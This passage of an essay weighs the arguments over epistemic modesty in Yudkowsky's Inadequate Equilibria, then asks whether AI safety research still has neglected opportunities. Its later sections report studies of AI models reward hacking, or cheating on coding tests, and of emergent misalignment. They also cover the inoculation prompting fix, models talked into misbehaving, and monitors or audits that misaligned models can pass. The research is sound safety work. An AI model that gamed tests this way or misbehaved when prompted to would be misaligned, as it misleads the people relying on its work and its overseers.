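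These examples refute Rule M, but Lewis doesn't hold it. He gives more weight to people with better records and more knowledge, which Rule M forbids. His own credence in God is about 0.1. He discounts the popularity of the belief because most believers didn't arrive at it independently, and he notes that better-informed people tend to be atheists. The example of God is therefore a stronger objection to Finney, who appealed to the whole of humanity. But most philosophers of religion believe in God, so Lewis still has to explain why these specialists should count for less. He suspects that believers are more likely to choose the specialty. That is a reasonable guess, but it is the same sort of judgement about a particular field that Yudkowsky makes about medicine.

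One reader of Yudkowsky's chapter pointed out that a modest person needn't accept any general rule. They can consistently think that people like them should defer about central banks and medicine, but not about God or about this opinion itself. Lewis uses a similar exemption to answer the objection that a modest person should reject his kind of modesty because most philosophers do. He would be modest about everything except modesty, which he admits is inelegant. But someone has to decide where the exceptions lie. Once both sides allow exceptions, they are arguing about how often experts fail and how reliably a person can tell when they do.

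The crackpot objection is stronger here than Yudkowsky allows. A trait is evidence of good judgement only if good judges have it more often than bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten judges some field better than its experts do. If 60% of those people and 50% of everyone else have studied cognitive biases, then having studied them raises your chance of being a better judge from 10% to only 12%. If 60% of the better judges and 5% of everyone else have beaten the experts in a long series of scored predictions, then having done so raises your chance from 10% to 57%.

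In *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), his review of the book, Hanson complains that Yudkowsky offers no data showing that his preferred clues, such as knowing probability theory, pick out better judges, which is a serious omission. The best evidence that anyone can know they have unusually good judgement comes from forecasting tournaments, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who persistently outperform professional analysts. Yudkowsky cites Tetlock's finding that commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving oneself was about three times as strong a predictor of becoming a superforecaster as intelligence. But superforecasters know how they compare with others because the tournaments scored their forecasts, and hardly anyone who thinks they have spotted a neglected treatment has a similar record to check.

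### What Aumann's theorem requires

Defenders of modesty often appeal to a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It concerns two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior probabilities and revise them perfectly as they learn. If each knows the other's current probability for a claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal. Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen extended the result to less perfect reasoners. Yudkowsky accepts the implication that if two people with the same priors fully understand each other's positions and still disagree, at least one has made a mistake.

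The theorem doesn't show who made the mistake, or imply that they should average their opinions. In a footnote, Lewis gives an example of Finney's in which averaging fails. Someone flips two coins out of sight, and both land heads. You see one coin and I see the other. Each of us says that the probability of two heads is 1/2. Each of us can then work out that the other saw heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. We should both move to 1, although the average of our opinions is still 1/2. Ideal reasoners reach agreement by working out what each other's opinions reveal, and people who just average their opinions skip that step.

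Yudkowsky has learned to defer to particular people. He once spent about two months writing a script that volunteers could use to teach others to avoid the sunk cost fallacy. His colleague Anna Salamon heard his reasons but still thought they should improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script failed, and he became more hesitant to disagree with her after a full discussion. By his account, deferring to whoever was better known would have meant following him rather than her. A reader replied that the modest course was to ask an experienced teacher, which seems right, at least as a first step.

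### Choosing an expert

Yudkowsky got his criticism of the Bank of Japan from the economist Scott Sumner and others, who had been making it for years. He argues that choosing between experts who already disagree is much easier than outdoing them, just as picking which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race is easier than winning it. He expects a person to improve substantially on civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, to put together a better solution for personal use about once a year, and to pick sides between experts often.

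The comparison with runners is right about effort, but it doesn't show that amateurs choose well. Someone betting on a race can look up the runners' previous times, but two schools of economists may argue for decades without a result that both accept. Yudkowsky concedes that many people who go looking for a contrarian expert end up with a faith healer.

Hanson thinks the book is two books for this reason. He praises the one about institutions, which explains how people can beat official advice by acting for themselves. For example, a driver with a GPS can do better than the road signs, because officials sometimes place signs to keep traffic away from residents who complain. But that doesn't help anyone decide which of two quarrelling experts is right. To do that reliably, you need to judge the dispute better than the experts in it, and being more sensible than the average person isn't enough.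 Sumner is more modest than his follower. In a passage Lewis quotes, he says that economists should search for the truth independently of the consensus, but that one who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy and not his own.

### Time-shares and status

Yudkowsky writes that he would take modesty seriously if he saw its advocates accomplish great things through it. In *Book Review* (2017), Scott Alexander calls these "very artificial goalposts", because the point of modesty is to avoid mistakes. Alexander's father used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share. The family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and he didn't buy, even though he still found the presentation convincing. Nobody becomes famous for such successes, so a comparison of great achievements leaves them out. Alexander compares Yudkowsky's book to an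 investment guide that points to Warren Buffett and advises everyone to buy shares.

He also complains that Yudkowsky gives only vague tips on when to prefer the outside view. Yudkowsky recommends spending most of your time on the question itself and less on how reliable you and the authorities are. This is sensible but wouldn't have helped at the time-share presentation. A *Book review* on the Bayesian Investor blog makes the related point that Yudkowsky treats the inside and outside views as rivals, while Tetlock advises forecasters to combine them and to look for comparable cases even when an event seems unique.

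Yudkowsky argues against modesty and then asks why people find it attractive. He attributes its appeal partly to an excessive fear of failing and partly to what he calls status regulation, the urge to put down anyone who claims a higher standing than they have. As evidence, he observes that people often accuse the ambitious of overconfidence but seldom accuse anyone of underconfidence, although the two errors are equally bad for accuracy. When he told people that his research institute had avoided some of academia's bad incentives, they seemed to hear him saying that its staff were better than academics.

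This may well describe some people. But Alexander points out that if John has never taken a maths class, his proof of a famous conjecture is probably wrong, and someone can say so without caring about John's rank. People who defer too much may just be misapplying a rule that usually works. The status explanation is also too easy for each side of a dispute to use against the other. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky sees his own circle as caring about truth while others seek status, and notes that people on many sides of many disputes believe the same of themselves.

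Lewis thinks admired contrarians are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. By the arithmetic of the $600 trial, someone with that record has good reason to run cheap tests of their ideas, but not to believe them before seeing the results. If the idea is an argument, Lewis suggests that the contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read it. The sceptic pays the fee if the argument changes the expert's mind, and the contrarian pays if it doesn't. But the expert may overlook the same thing that others have missed. When someone can try the idea directly, as Yudkowsky did with his light bulbs, the result doesn't depend on persuading an expert.

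## Whether AI safety should be expected to have neglected opportunities

Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 plenty of people were making AI more capable, but almost nobody was working on alignment, which is research on making AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Inadequate Equilibria* he asks whether he should have concluded that there was nothing useful to do, since academics would otherwise have been doing it. He had a personal stake in the answer, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field to his work and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded 25 years ago.

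His answer is no, because academics had little reason to look. They need a steady supply of papers in good journals, and long, uncertain projects don't provide one. MIRI relies on individual donations, so its staff could take on such projects if they accepted falling behind in the competition for journal space. In the book's research-funding model, this is the repairable case, because the donors wanted the result. According to *The role of academia in AI safety*, the early community relied on independent centres like MIRI because it thought academia wasn't ready for the task.

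This argument explains why useful work might have been neglected, but it gives no reason to think MIRI's projects would succeed. One reader of the book also used the argument against MIRI, saying that people whose salaries depend on a problem being hard are unlikely to notice a simple solution, and that MIRI had assumed from the start that there wasn't one.

MIRI's main bet was "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent reasons and decides. In the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, an early contributor to that theory calls it "an extremely fun field" without much connection to the AI systems that companies are building. Another commenter doubts that intelligence is simple enough to have a theory like those in physics. One person replies that people could have said the same of physics before Newton, and another adds that only a few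 people have seriously tried. Both replies are reasons to keep an open mind, but they don't make success likely.

Later work shows that alignment research can be productive, but much of it consists of experiments on language models that follow instructions, which didn't exist before 2015. An academic who ignored alignment in 2013 may have been right that there was little to test, even if their real reason was bad incentives.

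### Why neglect is both a good sign and a bad one

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar, count neglectedness as a reason to work on a problem. The first people to work on a problem can take the easiest gains, so one more person should achieve more in a neglected field than in a crowded one. Under the heuristic, however, neglect is a sign that there may be nothing to gain.

These views are compatible. The expected value of one more researcher is the chance that progress is possible, multiplied by what the researcher would add if it is. When a problem is neglected, progress is less likely to be possible, but one more researcher would add more if it is.

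Suppose one field has 10 researchers and another, equally important, has 1,000. If every doubling of a field brings the same amount of progress, one more researcher adds about 100 times as much in the small field, provided progress is possible there. Suppose the chance that progress is possible is 90% in the large field and, before considering its neglect, 50% in the small one. Let u be the chance that a field where progress is possible would still be this small, and assume that hopeless fields always stay small. The formula from the start of the report then gives these illustrative figures.

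| Chance u that a promising field is still this small | Chance that progress is possible in the small field | Value of one more researcher there, compared with the large field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 33% | 37 times as much |
| 10% | 9.1% | 10 times as much |
| 1% | 1.0% | about the same |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | a ninth as much |

On these assumptions, neglect is a good sign overall, unless nearly every promising field would have attracted many researchers by now. This conclusion depends heavily on the doubling rule, though. If a field produces nothing until it has 50 people and a large computer, the eleventh researcher adds nothing either. Neglect also counts less against an opportunity once someone has direct evidence for it, and hardly at all once an experiment has worked.

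### Who is looking, and for what

Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's size for several years, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of them did technical research. A count based on safety organisations can easily miss academics, and *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that their work matters a good deal. A commenter on that piece guesses that people connected with effective altruism do about 70% of the work, weighted by its value, and suspects that most academics supervising safety research haven't thought hard about long-term alignment.

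Funding is even more lopsided. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety, invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI during 2024 at about $252 billion, over 6,000 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the gap because it leaves out other funders and the companies' own safety teams, but safety's share would still be very small if both were counted.

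Whether 600 technical researchers is a lot or a few depends on how they are spread across topics. If each independent searcher has a 1% chance of success, as in the earlier arithmetic, a gain would almost never be missed with all 600 searching the same topic, but it usually would be with ten people on each of 60 topics. Most topics in the field are probably closer to the second case, and fashionable ones closer to the first.

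How long a gap lasts also depends on who profits from closing it. A coding assistant that cheats on its tests annoys paying customers, so the company that makes it has good reason to fix it. Anthropic found during training that its Claude 4 models could take harmful actions in fictional dilemmas and had become easier to talk into misbehaving, and decided that it needed better safety training. Gaps of this kind should close fast. Gaps should last longer in work that helps everyone, such as a way for outsiders to verify that a company's model is safe, because whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. *Who aligns the alignment researchers* argues that incentives push people towards making AI more capable, and that this is clearer for organisations than for individuals.

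Some work is hard to classify as alignment or capabilities research. *What just happened* argues that this distinction lost most of its meaning, and that a "pragmatic" style of alignment helped the three leading companies race ahead in the name of safety. If so, the number of people looking for improvements that companies have no reason to look for has grown less than the number of safety jobs.

Unequal access to resources makes this worse. Transformer reports that companies and non-profits now do much of the safety research that universities might once have done, because they have more resources and move faster. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a study with funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, tested one model in one main setting because its researchers lacked computing power. So the researchers with the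 best tools often work on problems that companies already have a commercial reason to solve, and those who are free to study other problems have fewer resources.

### A cheap idea that worked

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a model might pass a programming test by writing code that returns the one answer the test checks. Developers usually respond by improving the test. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) kept the flawed training examples and instead added a line to each training prompt asking for code that works only on the given test. They removed the line when they used the model.

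It sounds like a way to teach cheating, but training changes a model only where its behaviour differs from the examples. If the model already cheats when told to, there is little left for it to learn. Wichers and colleagues sketch this as a formula:

change in the habit = k × (T − E).

Here T is how often the training examples show the bad behaviour, E is how often the untrained model shows it when told to, and k is the share of the change that remains when the instruction is removed. As an invented example, suppose that every training example cheats, and that the model cheats 5% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to. Training without the instruction could raise the default rate by up to 95 points. Training with the instruction leaves the model only 10 points to learn, so if k is 0.8, the default rate rises by 8 points to 13%.

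In the coding experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on solutions that all cheated, then tested its code on hidden cases. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct code more often than before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. The method also reduced sycophancy in maths tutoring, rudeness in online arguments and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The exact wording can matter. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" that way.

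A second team, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), had the same idea. *Inoculation Prompting* studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Adding one sentence to the training prompts, telling the model it was a malicious assistant, sharply reduced this misbehaviour across three datasets, though some prompts could still bring it out.

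Later tests mostly support the idea. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time during training with such an instruction, and almost never once the instruction was removed. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), a newer Qwen model trained on cheating solutions cheated on 96.3% of new problems. With inoculation and some clean examples, the figure was 4.9%, though the clean examples account for part of the drop. The same method did badly on another model, OLMo, whose harassment score rose from 8.8 to 20.3 out of 100.

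This was a real gap, and filling it took very little effort. Africa and Holmes write that Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6. But the gap may not have existed for long. Researchers described emergent misalignment in early 2025, and by October two teams had independently found the same remedy. Someone who thought of it the following winter would have been correct to assume it was taken, though the same assumption would probably have been wrong a year earlier.

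### A popular idea that disappointed

Sparse autoencoders attracted far more attention. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder approximates each list as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a recognisable concept, such as deception, and so let them read a model's reasoning or monitor it for danger.

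In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with a linear probe, an old and simple method that learns one weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. The important test used requests unlike those in the training data, including attempts to trick the model, and the linear probe was nearly perfect on it. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

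The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result. The test doesn't rule out other uses, since a probe requires someone to name the concept in advance, and an autoencoder may help when nobody knows what to look for. But the result is a good example of why p matters, because sparse autoencoders had an attractive theory and many capable people working on them, yet did worse on this job than an existing method that required fewer resources.

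Less prominent ideas fail too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training models on synthetic documents could provide the benefit of inoculation, and found that it didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

One success and one disappointment are too few to estimate how often safety ideas work, and people remember both cases because the results were striking. Estimating a base rate would require a list of promising ideas written down before anyone tested them. The Erdős problems website provides such a list for one area of mathematics, but AI safety has no comparable list.

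### How much is probably left

The main reason to expect neglected opportunities in AI safety is that many of its problems are new. Nobody could have tested a fix for emergent misalignment before somebody noticed it, and each generation of models can behave in ways that no earlier researcher could have studied. Even a rapidly growing field may have only a handful of people working on any one of these problems, and they may overlook the same things. One person who had spoken to funders in the field reported that most of them judge proposals by superficial markers and don't examine the technical details. If so, several rejections may be little more evidence against a proposal than one.

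However, the workforce nearly tripled in three years, and a visible success now quickly attracts follow-up work. Africa and Holmes cite at least eight works from 2026 that extend inoculation, attack it or offer an alternative. With the original method, anyone can bring the bad behaviour back by typing an instruction like the one used in training. Africa and Holmes address this by replacing the English instruction with an invented word that users can't type, which worked on reward hacking but failed on sycophancy and harassment. Funders are also looking for neglected projects, so someone has probably already seen any proposal that is cheap, easy to explain and quick to test.

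Together these points suggest that the heuristic gives strong reason to doubt that an obvious variation on last year's popular method is a neglected opportunity. It gives much less reason to doubt this of a question that has only just arisen with a new model, or one whose answer no company could sell.

### When AI systems do the searching

AI systems may soon use up many of the easy gains, as OpenAI's sweep of open problems has begun to do in mathematics. The same could happen in parts of safety research. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation prompts which draw out more bad behaviour before training usually prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. Measuring how much bad behaviour a prompt draws out takes no training run, so an AI agent could try thousands of wordings and keep the best. Someone who plans to spend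 a year finding better inoculation prompts by hand should expect AI agents to find them sooner.

However, a computer can check a mathematical proof, and most safety research has no equivalent check. A safety experiment gives a score, and a bad method can score well. Africa and Holmes also tested a technique that channels the bad behaviour into separate parameters and then deletes them. On their Qwen coding model, it reduced cheating to 0.0%, the best result of any method, but correct code also fell to 0.1% because training had broken the model. An agent trying only to reduce cheating would have picked this technique.

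Adding a second score catches that failure but misses others. The inoculated Qwen model would have passed on both scores, because it cheated on only 4.9% of problems in ordinary use and still wrote plenty of correct code. Someone had to think of also measuring how often it cheated when a prompt asked it to, which was 75.6% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the model before training.

Companies have the same difficulty with the models they release. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits hadn't warned it of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without breaking the rules. AI agents searching for safety methods that scored well on the earlier audits could have passed every test without fixing the problem. More agents wouldn't necessarily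 have helped, since copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems. The most lasting gains may therefore come from working out what to measure, which is hard to delegate to agents that need a score before they can start searching.
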